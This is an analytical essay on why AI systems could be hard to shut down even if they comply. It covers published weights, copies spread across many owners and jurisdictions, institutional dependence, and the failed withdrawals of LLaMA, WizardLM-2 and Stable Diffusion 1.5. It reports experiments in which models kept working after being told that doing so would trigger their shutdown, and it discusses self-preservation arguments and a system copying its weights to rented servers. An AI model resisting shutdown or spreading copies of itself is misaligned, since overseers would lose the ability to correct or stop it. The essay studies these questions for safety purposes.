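# Why AI systems could be hard to stop even if they do not resist: released weights, dependence and distributed computing

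## Weights, running copies and what it means to stop an AI system

People have long debated whether they could shut down a dangerous AI system. Most writing on the question concerns systems that might resist, since a machine with a goal could try to keep itself running to reach it. But a system that does not resist could also be hard to stop if strangers hold copies of it, the computers that run it belong to many owners in many countries, or institutions have come to rely on it. To judge how serious these obstacles are, it helps to know what an AI model physically consists of and what happens when someone uses one.

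### From a request to a chip and back

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes many examples and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's output comes close to what the developer wants. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in a 2024 report on published weights that these numbers determine which output the model produces for a given input. The file does nothing until someone loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and runs the calculation that turns an input into an output. This calculation is called inference.

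When a user types a question into a chatbot's web page, the question travels over the internet to a data centre. Guhathakurta, Toslali and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate Before You Scale*, describe how software there first handles such a request. Admission control lets it in or holds it back when the system is overloaded, and a router then picks one of many "instances" to handle it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Simple is Better*, define an instance as the smallest unit that can serve requests. Each instance holds one complete copy of the model's weights, on a single GPU or across several if the model is too large for one. A plainer name for an instance is a "running copy", meaning one set of weights loaded on hardware and doing inference.

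On the chosen instance, the request waits in a queue until the GPUs are free. The model then processes the whole question at once and produces the first token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, calculating each from the question and the tokens so far. The tokens appear on the user's screen as the model produces them. Each step processes a batch of requests together, so one running copy answers many people at once. A popular service still needs many copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

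An instance keeps intermediate results in memory so that it doesn't have to process the same text again at every step. Guhathakurta and colleagues explain that when memory runs out, the instance discards some of these results and recalculates them later. Another instance with the same weights could also recalculate them from the text of the conversation. Very little is therefore lost when one instance stops, which helps the company keep its service running but also makes it harder to stop a model by shutting down a single machine.

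How much hardware a running copy needs depends largely on the size of the weights, and both can be reduced after a model's release. Llama-2-70B, which Meta published in 2023, has about 70 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 140 gigabytes, more than the 96 gigabytes of memory on each of the Nvidia H20 GPUs that Zhang and colleagues used in their tests. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same weights take up about 35 gigabytes and fit on one such GPU, usually with some loss of quality. Anyone who has the weights can quantize them, and NTIA points out that this requires no new training data.

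### Who holds the weights

In this example, the developer kept the weights, and the user reached the model only through servers that the developer runs or has authorised. Users access a hosted model like this through a web page or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. The developer can monitor the traffic, block a user, replace the model or switch off the servers.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's file for anyone to download. Requests are processed the same way as before, but the servers can now belong to anybody. According to NTIA, the developer cannot withdraw people's access or see what they do with the model on their own or rented machines. People can also alter the model in ways the developer never intended, for example by training it further so that its safeguards stop working.

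Many people use open-weight models without owning a GPU, because companies download the published weights and sell access to the models. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a full year of traffic on one such platform, which it calls CompanyX. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the platform handled 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users, or roughly 17 million requests a day. It hosted DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi models, all from Chinese developers, and customers could add their own models. The records cover 9,174 models and 875,921 serving instances. The instance count includes every instance that appeared at some point in the year, so far fewer were running at any one moment, but it shows how routinely running copies start and end.

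### Four things that stopping can mean

People who talk about stopping an AI system may have any of four tasks in mind:

1. Ending one running copy, by halting a program or cutting the power to a machine.
2. Ending one company's service, which means ending every running copy on the servers that the company controls.
3. Ending every running copy of a model, whoever runs it.
4. Ending all systems with a given ability, such as the ability to break into computer networks without human help, whichever models they use.

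Operators routinely shut down individual running copies of a model, and they design their services so that users do not notice. Zhang and colleagues mention that a provider may run several clusters of the same model for reliability, and that Alibaba's platform commonly sends requests to another cluster when one nears capacity. An engineer who shut down one instance would mostly cause a short delay.

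Ending one company's service is a bigger job. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who considers a local cutoff technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks that doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible. The Indian Express (2026) is more doubtful even about a single company, because its systems may run in data centres across the globe, with backups that preserve the work if one of them fails. This is a real difficulty for someone who can cut off only one building. It is less of a difficulty for a company that controls all the machines, because its software has to keep track of its running copies in order to send them work. The router that Zhang and colleagues built keeps a permanent connection to every instance.

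Stopping an AI system at one level can leave the next unaffected, as the example of DeepSeek-R1 shows. The Chinese company DeepSeek published this open-weight model in January 2025. If DeepSeek discovered something dangerous in R1 and shut down its own service, it would have stopped everything it controls. But R1 was also among the busiest models on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied. A platform like that runs its own copy of the model on machines DeepSeek cannot switch off, so its customers would notice no change. Even if every such platform and private owner agreed to stop running R1, customers could still send the same requests to a Kimi or MiniMax model, and the dangerous ability would remain available if those models shared it.

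The third and fourth tasks are also hard to define. Nixon and colleagues' records include 5,252 private models, some of which customers had trained further for their own purposes. An order to stop "the model" would have to specify whether it covers a customer's slightly altered version of R1. An order to stop an ability would need a test for that ability, and someone would have to apply the test to future models.

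Some dangers require less than the most ambitious kind of stopping. If a company has given its system access to something it should never have had, ending that company's service probably solves the problem. Vermeer believes local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. But if a model with published weights has a dangerous ability, ending the developer's service would not be enough, because the model also runs elsewhere.

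### "We could just switch it off"

People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe often argue that if a system starts to do serious harm, its owners can turn it off, because it runs on machines that people own and that need power. This is a strong objection for a hosted model, because a single company can turn off every authorised copy. A bill before the US Congress would require developers of advanced AI to keep that ability.

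The usual reply is that the system might resist. A system is generally more likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are, if it keeps running, so one that pursues them competently may avoid shutdown even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Some experimental evidence supports this. In a study reviewed in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) still answered further problems in 88 to 95 percent of cases. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the figure to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The task had no harmful consequences, though, and a team at Google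 DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. The experiment shows that resistance can occur, but it is much weaker evidence of how a system would behave if its actions were about to cause a disaster.

### Obstacles that do not depend on resistance

This reply depends on a motivational obstacle, meaning an obstacle to stopping the system that comes from its own tendency to avoid being stopped. A non-motivational obstacle has some other source, so it would remain even if every running copy halted as soon as it received a request to stop.

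Even if every AI system would comply with an instruction to stop, some could still be hard to stop. A running copy receives only the input that its operator's software passes to it. If a government announced on every television channel that a model must stop, a copy on a private server would keep running because nobody had entered the announcement as input. Compliance also does not prevent a restart. When a running copy halts, the file of weights stays on the disk unchanged, and the owner can load it again a minute later.

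*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists reasons why people might not be able to just switch off a dangerous AI system. One is that AI systems might develop a drive for self-preservation, which does not apply if they do not resist. Several others still apply. People might hand over tasks such as running energy grids and then lose the skills to take them back. Devoted users might fight a shutdown, as people invested in Bitcoin would. Malicious operators might decline to turn their systems off. A catastrophe might also unfold so fast that a request to stop would come too late.

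Hendrycks and colleagues expect selection pressures to favour AI systems that are harder to stop from spreading. A system could spread in this way because it is motivated to evade requests to stop, or merely because people find it useful and keep making copies.

The two kinds of obstacle can also produce each other. If a system copied its own weights to rented servers to escape a shutdown, the cause would be the system's motivation. But the copies would then be as hard to track down as copies made by a person, even if each one would halt on request.

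Three obstacles that do not depend on an AI system's motives matter most for the switch-off objection. The first is released weights. Once a developer has published the file, anyone who has downloaded it can start new running copies, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risks across borders as irreversible. The second is dispersed hardware. Running copies may sit on machines with so many owners, in so many jurisdictions, that no single person or government can switch them all off. The third is dependence. Users or institutions may stand to lose so much without a system, even with the best replacement, that those who can stop it choose not to. Only dependence can apply in full to a hosted model, whose developer still has all the weights and can reach every server.

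## The argument that a system could be hard to stop without resisting

The usual reply to the switch-off objection, that a system might resist, is itself in dispute. Thorstad reviews the arguments for it and finds that they fall short of what they need to prove. His subject is a claim he calls Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty, which concerns the design of agents, meaning AI systems that act to achieve goals. According to this claim, it is difficult to design an agent with three characteristics:

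1. It shuts down on request in circumstances where its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.
2. It does not try to prevent such a request in those circumstances.
3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

The last condition rules out an agent that never does anything, which would meet the first two. Thorstad argues that existing arguments that it would be hard to design an agent meeting all three conditions need more assumptions and more evidence. He does not claim that it would be easy.

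### What an agent would do if someone asked it to stop

Thorstad objects to the familiar argument that staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. He points out that an agent can have several goals, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against resisting shutdown. The argument also has to hold when the agent is about to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have, so an agent that would avoid an ordinary shutdown might accept shutdown in that case.

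The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a more formal argument in 2024. In his model, an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. From six assumptions, he proves that an agent will reliably choose prevention if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad replies that nobody in this model has asked the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would like to eat something foul it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop also gives an agent reason to think that carrying on could end badly, and an agent that cared about this might shut down even if it would otherwise have preferred to continue.

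Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) consider situations that an agent never met in training. They assume, roughly, that training does not shape the agent's goals for such situations, so every set of goals that fits the training is equally likely. They construct a situation in which shutting down is one option among many and few of the possible goals favour it. Thorstad rejects the assumption because current models apply what they learned in training to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

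He also warns that guarding against resistance can have a drawback. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple game-playing agents to have no preference between longer and shorter games, which removes one reason to avoid shutdown. In one example, an agent can press a button that gives it three extra moves, enough to collect more coins. An agent with no preference about game length presses the button only some of the time, however many coins it would gain.

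All these disputes are about dispositions, meaning what an agent tends to do in given circumstances. Thorstad does not discuss copies, hardware or dependence, so his criticism neither refutes nor supports the argument that these could make a system hard to stop. But it makes that argument more important, because if the evidence for resistance is as weak as he thinks, people who reject the switch-off objection need other reasons to reject it.

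### Obstacles that need no motive

By 2023, writers on AI risk had identified six properties that can make a system hard to switch off. Most of these can arise without any motive on the system's part.

| Property | How it makes stopping harder | Does it need a motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The system gains influence or does damage before anyone can act | No |
| Concealment | People do not notice the system's power or its harmful effects in time | No, though a deceptive system could hide them on purpose |
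| Redundancy | Backups and spare copies keep the service going when one machine stops | No, because engineers add them for reliability |
| Dependence | Stopping the system would damage other things that people value | No |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection defeat or deter attempts to stop it | Usually, though its owners could also defend it |
| Expansion | The system spreads to more machines | No, if people do the copying |

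Redundancy, dependence and expansion closely match the three obstacles of dispersed hardware, dependence and released weights. Speed and concealment do not disable any off switch, but they use up the time people have to press it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a fuller account of how such obstacles could build up. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and grades each by how easily they could reverse it.

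| Grade | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods that need ever less computing power; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of models that can run and copy themselves without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips that governments cannot track; new chip production that they cannot track; training spread over many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
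| Reversible | Ways of defeating the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international inspection; a lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Released weights fall under the first grade, while untracked hardware and dependence fall under the second. These grades are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements. He also thinks the pathways interact. For example, he expects dependence on AI to worsen the effects of releasing a dangerous model.

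The agreement Barnett has in mind would ban training above a certain amount of computing but let people keep using existing models, as long as these were not catastrophically dangerous. He concentrates on training partly because halting running copies would be much harder. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run.

This difference affects how much of his table applies to stopping. His grades for released models and untracked chips apply directly, since both make running copies harder to reach. Cheaper training matters mainly to someone who wants to end an ability altogether, because it lets other people build new models that share it. Dependence is a bigger obstacle to stopping than to restraint. Barnett hopes to make restraint less of a burden by letting people keep using the AI they already have, but an order to stop a system would take that AI away.

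### The argument in four premises

These pieces fit together into one argument:

1. People will need to stop some AI systems for reasons other than resistance.
2. To stop a system, people must find its running copies, have the means and the authority to halt them, and accept the loss of what the system does.
3. Released weights and dispersed hardware make it harder to find and halt the copies, and dependence makes the loss greater.
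4. Released weights, dispersed hardware and dependence are all growing and are hard to reverse.

If all four premises are true, some systems that people need to stop will be hard to stop even though they would comply, and the problem will get worse. Each premise needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating evidence for one step towards a disaster as evidence for the whole sequence. For instance, the existence of a million downloaded copies does not show that anyone will ever need to halt them.

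The second premise is that stopping a system has three requirements, and copies keep running if any one of them is unmet. A regulator who wants to end a model's use in one country has to know which companies and individuals run it. She also needs a way to halt their copies, such as a court order they will obey or police who can seize the machines. And she or the politicians above her must be willing to take away whatever the model was doing for its users.

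Released weights mainly make copies of a system hard to find. Dispersed hardware makes them hard to find and also hard to shut down, since a regulator may locate a copy abroad and have no authority over it. If hospitals depend on the system, she might know where every machine is and have full authority over all of them, but hesitate to shut them down because the hospitals would lose a system they rely on. People can disagree about whether she is then unable to stop it or merely unwilling.

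The fourth premise has the least direct support. Barnett reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, but also that a few large data centres still hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. He presents widespread dependence as a future possibility. His strongest case is for irreversibility, since nobody can undo a release when anyone may have made another copy. But the problem would grow only if developers kept publishing models and the new ones were more dangerous than the old.

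### A working definition of shutdown difficulty

The three requirements in the second premise can each be treated as a cost, which gives a way to define how hard a system is to stop. Shutdown difficulty is the least cost at which a given actor can bring the running copies of a system below a given number by a given time. In symbols,

D = min (F + H + L),

where F is the cost of finding the copies, H is the cost of halting them and L is the loss from doing without the system. The minimum is over every plan that would leave fewer than the chosen number of copies running at the deadline. If the actor has no such plan, the difficulty is infinite.

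This is a working definition, not an established one. Whether a system counts as hard to stop depends on who is trying to stop it, what counts as the system, how many copies must be stopped and by when. A developer, a police force and an alliance of governments have different powers, and the system may or may not include versions that customers have altered.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model on its own servers and wants fewer than ten running by midnight. Its software already lists every copy, so F is close to zero, and an engineer can halt them all with a few commands, so H is small. Nearly all the difficulty comes from L, the loss to the model's users.

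Now suppose the company published the weights last year and 500 strangers each run one copy at home. The company can still cut the total from 10,500 to 500 by midnight. To get below ten, somebody would have to find and halt at least 491 private copies, some of them perhaps in countries that refuse to help. The difficulty of reaching that target may be infinite for the company acting alone before midnight, and very high but finite for a group of governments with a year to do it.

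How many copies someone needs to stop depends on the danger. If criminals use a model to send fraudulent emails in bulk, cutting the number of copies from 10,500 to 500 could prevent most of the harm. If a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, one remaining copy might be enough for a disaster. A definition that counted only complete shutdown as stopping a system would treat these two cases alike.

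The formula combines money, lost privacy, political conflict and sometimes lives, and people disagree about how to weigh these against each other. Sienicki and Sienicki face the same problem when they compare what AI systems can do with people's capacity to control them. They treat the gap between the two as a concept because neither side has an agreed measure. It may therefore be more honest to report F, H and L separately than to add them up. The definition also counts copies only at the deadline. An owner could restart a copy the next morning, so an actor who wants a lasting result has to keep finding and halting copies.

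### Would a compliant system ever need stopping?

A critic could reject the first premise by arguing that if a system halts whenever someone asks it to, it can do little harm before its operator notices the problem and asks. On this view, resistance is what makes AI dangerous, and the other obstacles concern systems that nobody has a serious reason to stop.

The weakness in this objection is that a compliant system obeys its operator, who may be the one causing the harm. Someone using a model to commit fraud will not tell it to stop. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a disaster that begins with human misuse may involve a system that works exactly as intended and has little autonomy.

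Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider this defence inherently brittle. They expect AI to behave much like earlier technologies and regard catastrophic scenarios involving AI with its own goals as speculative, so they have no reason to exaggerate the danger. Their example is an attacker who uses a model to write a convincing email to a company's employee. Nothing the model receives shows whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords, because only the attacker's own program connects it to the rest of the plan.

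People may also discover a fault only after a system is in wide use. A medical model could pass every test and still give dangerous advice about a rare combination of drugs. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to catch many problems early by trying a system on less important tasks before trusting it with critical ones, but they also say that AI's risks are difficult to determine before deployment. If the medical model's weights were public, its developer could only announce the fault and hope that everyone running a copy heard and acted.

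Accidents support the first premise less strongly. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and misbehaves, causing a catastrophic loss of data. People would certainly want to stop such an agent. But if it complied and one company ran it, they could stop it as soon as somebody noticed, as the critic says. The remaining danger would be that it did the damage before anyone noticed.

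Many systems can also cause harm together even if each would look acceptable on its own. If banks, hospitals and power companies all use the same model, a single flaw can affect them all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. An individual operator might see no reason to stop. A bank, for example, might know only that its own software had made an odd decision. A request to halt would have to come from someone who could see the whole pattern.

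These replies show that people could need to stop a system that does not resist. The clearest case is misuse of an open-weight model, because the person who can turn the system off wants it to keep running. The replies do not show how often such cases would happen or how much would be at stake. Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is conceptual, and they stress that even severe disruption is a long way from extinction. The first premise is therefore easy to accept for serious harm but much harder to establish for existential catastrophe.

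### Could resilience make stopping unnecessary?

Another objection is that, although some systems will be hard to stop, stopping them is not the best protection. In the fraudulent email example, a company can filter its employees' messages, block malicious websites and limit what an attacker can do with a stolen password. These defences work whichever model or person wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor base the policy proposals in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on resilience, which they define, using a borrowed definition, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI through policies such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They consider such policies infeasible to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already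 widespread and the costs keep falling. They also think these policies leave society brittle. A country that relies on keeping a model's weights secret may have little other protection if someone leaks them.

They reject plans that rely on controlling the model everywhere, but they support some ways of stopping a system. They recommend circuit breakers, which automatically halt an operation when it crosses a safety threshold, and fail-safes, which return a malfunctioning system to a safe state. A bank could install either without being able to halt anybody else's copy of the model.

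They also accept that released weights cannot be recalled. They class a ban on open-weight models as nonproliferation partly because nobody can control a model's further spread once it is public. So they agree with much of the third premise, but they conclude instead that if people cannot count on stopping a model, they should prepare for bad actors having it.

Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, supports this with the history of computer security. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. These programs helped attackers, but defenders also used them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, which they could inspect more closely than attackers could. The essay also says that open-weight models trail the most capable closed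 ones by only a few months, so restricting access would cause only a short delay. For biological weapons, it recommends defences at later steps, such as better screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

This is a good reason to have other defences besides the ability to stop a model, but a less convincing reason to neglect that ability. Software companies can repair some weaknesses quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. They also describe governments' record on resilience as underwhelming. If a dangerous capability reaches open-weight models within months and a hospital needs years to strengthen its defences, there will be a long period in which people have strong reason to want to stop the model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

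They make a larger concession about systems far more capable than today's. Their 2025 essay lists open model releases among policies that would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. But changing course can prevent only future releases. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, being ready to change course would be of little use after the most serious mistakes.

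Measures that build resilience can also make a system easier or harder to shut down. A hospital that has rehearsed working without its AI system is better protected if the system fails or comes under attack. It also has less to lose if someone turns the system off, which lowers L. Publishing powerful models so that defenders everywhere can use them raises F and H, because it puts more copies in the hands of people whom no authority can easily find or compel. A government could pay for the hospital's rehearsals without encouraging the release of every model.

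## Why released weights cannot be taken back

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. A few months later, the company published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people downloaded more than 3 million times in one month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares the two cases. If testers found an equally serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could stop offering the weights, but everyone who already had them could keep using and sharing them.

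Recall means getting back or deleting every copy of weights that have left the developer's control. This differs from shutdown, which means stopping the running copies of the model. A failed recall harms nobody by itself, but anyone who still has the weights can start the model again.

### How copies multiply

Downloading a model's weights creates an identical copy, which its owner can run without contacting the developer and can pass on to others. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists hosting websites, links on social media and USB sticks among the ways people distribute models.

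Some people upload unchanged copies, called mirrors, to other pages. Others publish altered versions. They may quantize the weights so the model fits on a smaller computer, or fine-tune them, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. An altered version contains different numbers, so a search for the exact original file would miss it.

Casper and colleagues describe better ways to recognise altered copies. Researchers have traced family trees of models from the weights alone, and developers can plant a watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern that identifies them. A website could use these methods to discover that an uploaded file is a disguised copy of a forbidden model, but nobody can use them to find a copy on a hard drive in a private house.

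It is also impossible to prove that every copy is gone. Suppose a company agrees to delete a model and lets an inspector search all its computers, and the inspector finds nothing. An employee may still have put a copy on a portable drive the week before, without the inspector or the company's managers knowing. Unlike a thief whose stolen painting has been recovered, someone who hands over a copy of a model's weights may have kept others.

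### If 10,000 people had a copy

Suppose 10,000 people each have one copy, and a campaign gets each of them to delete it with a probability of 0.999. On average, 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 copies survive. Every copy disappears only if all 10,000 deletions succeed, which has a probability of 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045 percent. The probability that at least one copy remains is therefore

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995,

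or about 99.995 percent. A success rate of 99.9 percent would be extraordinary for a campaign that has to reach strangers in many countries, yet it is nowhere near enough. To have a 99 percent chance that no copy survives, the campaign could afford a failure rate of only about one in a million.

This calculation assumes that the deletions are independent, meaning that knowing one person's decision doesn't help predict anyone else's. Suppose instead that all 10,000 files are on one website, whose operator will obey an order to delete them all with a probability of 0.999 and will otherwise delete none. The expected number of survivors is still ten, but the probability that any survive is only 0.1 percent.

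Real copies include both cases. A few large websites hold many of them and might obey the same order, while other copies are on private drives whose owners each decide whether to delete them. A government might therefore remove most public copies quite easily without much reducing the chance that a private one survives.

The owners also differ in their willingness to delete the file. If 9,990 of them would delete it when asked and ten never would, the average success rate is again 99.9 percent, but exactly ten copies will survive. Those ten owners may well include the people whose plans prompted the recall.

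The number of copies can grow during a campaign to remove them. People who hear that a model is about to disappear have a reason to save it, and anyone who has kept the file can upload it again.

### Attempts to withdraw a model

Meta lost control of the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, without releasing them to the public. In February 2023, it began sharing them with researchers who applied for access. In early March, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from each other, so no single server holds the only copy. After that, people could get the model even if Meta rejected their applications.

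In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours. According to Android Authority, the team said it had accidentally skipped a required check for toxic output. But 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again. OctoAI, a company that sold access to open-weight models, wrote in *toxicity test results for wizardlm 2 8x22b* that Microsoft withdrew the model almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it for customers.

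Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, has remained available for years after its original page disappeared. The company Runway published it on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Another company, Stability AI, asked the site to remove it as leaked intellectual property but later withdrew the request, according to the discussion in Hugging Face's *Report: Legal issue(s)*. Runway's page disappeared in August 2024, as the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned others on the site. When another user, aki0327, asked for help with the missing page in *License Agreement Error*, someone replied with a link to a new page with the same content.

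In April 2025, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 3.77 million downloads for that mirror, and in November Hugging Face showed 2.36 million. The figure can fall because it counts only recent downloads. It also overstates the number of people involved, since a program may download the same file many times. Even so, the model was still in heavy use more than a year after its original page disappeared.

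Microsoft had a similar experience with VibeVoice, a system that turns text into speech, which it published on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways it had not intended. The day before, someone had uploaded a copy of the largest model's weights to the mirror *vibevoice-models*, where they are still available. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute it. According to the mirror's description, the weights still contain Microsoft's precautions, such as a spoken notice that AI generated the speech.

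Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October 2026 the website Hugging Face, rather than the developer, took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The creator of this version had removed the model's safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks. Another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, by the same creator, stayed on the site, as did similar models from other people.

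None of these cases was a serious attempt to recall a model. Runway and Microsoft each lost or removed their own page, and Hugging Face left the mirror of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in place although it could have deleted it. The cases are good evidence that copies spread quickly and remain available after the original is gone, but they do not show what a government could achieve by ordering every large website to remove a model.

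Withdrawing a model can also do some good even if copies remain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* acknowledges that nobody can roll back an open release, but recommends halting downloads, which can still slow the model's spread. It also suggests replacing the withdrawn model with a safer version, so people have less reason to look for the old one.

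### What is already beyond recall

The example of 10,000 copies is probably modest for a popular model. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by January 2026 people had downloaded the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face. If one in 100,000 of those downloads had left a separate private copy of some Qwen model, there would be 10,000 such copies. Developers had also built 113,000 variations on the Qwen models. Many variations on open models are made to remove safeguards. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

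Developers can still decide to publish less. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and has since offered its most capable models only through its own servers, though it promises to keep publishing smaller ones. When a company stops publishing its best models, it adds less to the stock of weights that cannot be recalled, so the problem may grow more slowly. But the older Qwen models remain on thousands of computers, and other companies are still publishing. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has released the weights of Kimi K3 and that Meta plans to release those of Muse Spark 1.2.

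The danger from published models depends partly on how far they trail the best closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 report by the research organisation Epoch AI that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 that put it at 6 to 12 months.

These estimates predate the leading open models of 2026. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but claims that it beat two of their advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot is describing its own product on one kind of task, so its claim supports only the weaker conclusion that the lag varies a lot between tasks.

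If released models are 12 months behind the best hosted models, they can now do most of what the best hosted models could do a year ago, and nobody can recall the files. The lag may grow or shrink, but that will not remove the abilities that are already public.

A model's capabilities may increase after its release. Casper and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its performance well above what its developer advertised. A model that seems harmless at release could therefore become more dangerous when somebody finds a better way to use it.

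### Ways to keep control after a release

Developers and researchers have tried to reduce this problem with some methods that preserve someone's ability to stop a model and others that try to make the model incapable of certain dangerous things.

| Method | Can someone stop the model after release? | Does it limit what the model can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Only through the courts, if they can identify and reach the user | No |
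| Gated or staged release | Yes, until users have the weights | No, but it may reveal faults in time |
| Split deployment | Yes, by switching off the developer's part | No |
| Hardware lock | Possibly, if the hardware needs continuing permission | No |
| Encrypted weights | Yes, by refusing to encrypt new requests | No |
| Tamper-resistant training | No | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
| Filtered training data | No | Yes, unless the user supplies the missing knowledge |

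A licence sets out what users may do with a model. Meta's licence forbade military uses, but Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models anyway. A licence is nearly useless against an anonymous criminal, though it is more useful against a large company with a reputation and assets to lose. Many popular models also have licences that permit almost any use.

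Gated release means giving access only to approved people, and staged release means widening access step by step. A developer might begin with a hosted version, watch what people do with it and publish the weights several months later. If a serious fault appears in the first stage, the developer can still withdraw the model completely. The developer therefore knows more when deciding whether to take the irreversible step of publishing the weights. But the benefit depends on what the developer shares with early users. Meta gated LLaMA by giving approved researchers the weights themselves, so a single leak was enough to make them available to people without approval.

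Split deployment keeps part of the model on the developer's servers while the user runs the rest. The model cannot produce an answer without both parts, so the developer can stop it by switching off the servers. The two parts have to communicate for every token, which slows the answer down. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the withheld part if it is small. Nobody yet knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this.

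Two other methods tie the weights to something the user cannot copy. A hardware lock lets the model run only on particular secure chips. If those chips also needed fresh permission every month, the developer could stop the model by withholding it. But Casper and colleagues think the need for specialised hardware would put off many users, and expect the method to help only in niche applications.

The other method uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could publish encrypted weights and keep the only key for encrypting users' requests, so each user would need the developer's help with every request. Existing tools can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Llama-2-70B is roughly a thousand times larger.

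These methods work only because the developer keeps something that users need to run the model. Casper and colleagues do not count split, locked or encrypted models as open-weight in the usual sense, since users cannot run the whole model on their own. A user who has everything she needs to run a model can continue without the developer's permission, and this independence makes open weights attractive. Better engineering could make the restrictions less of a nuisance, but it could not give her full independence while also letting the developer stop the model.

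### Removing a dangerous ability instead

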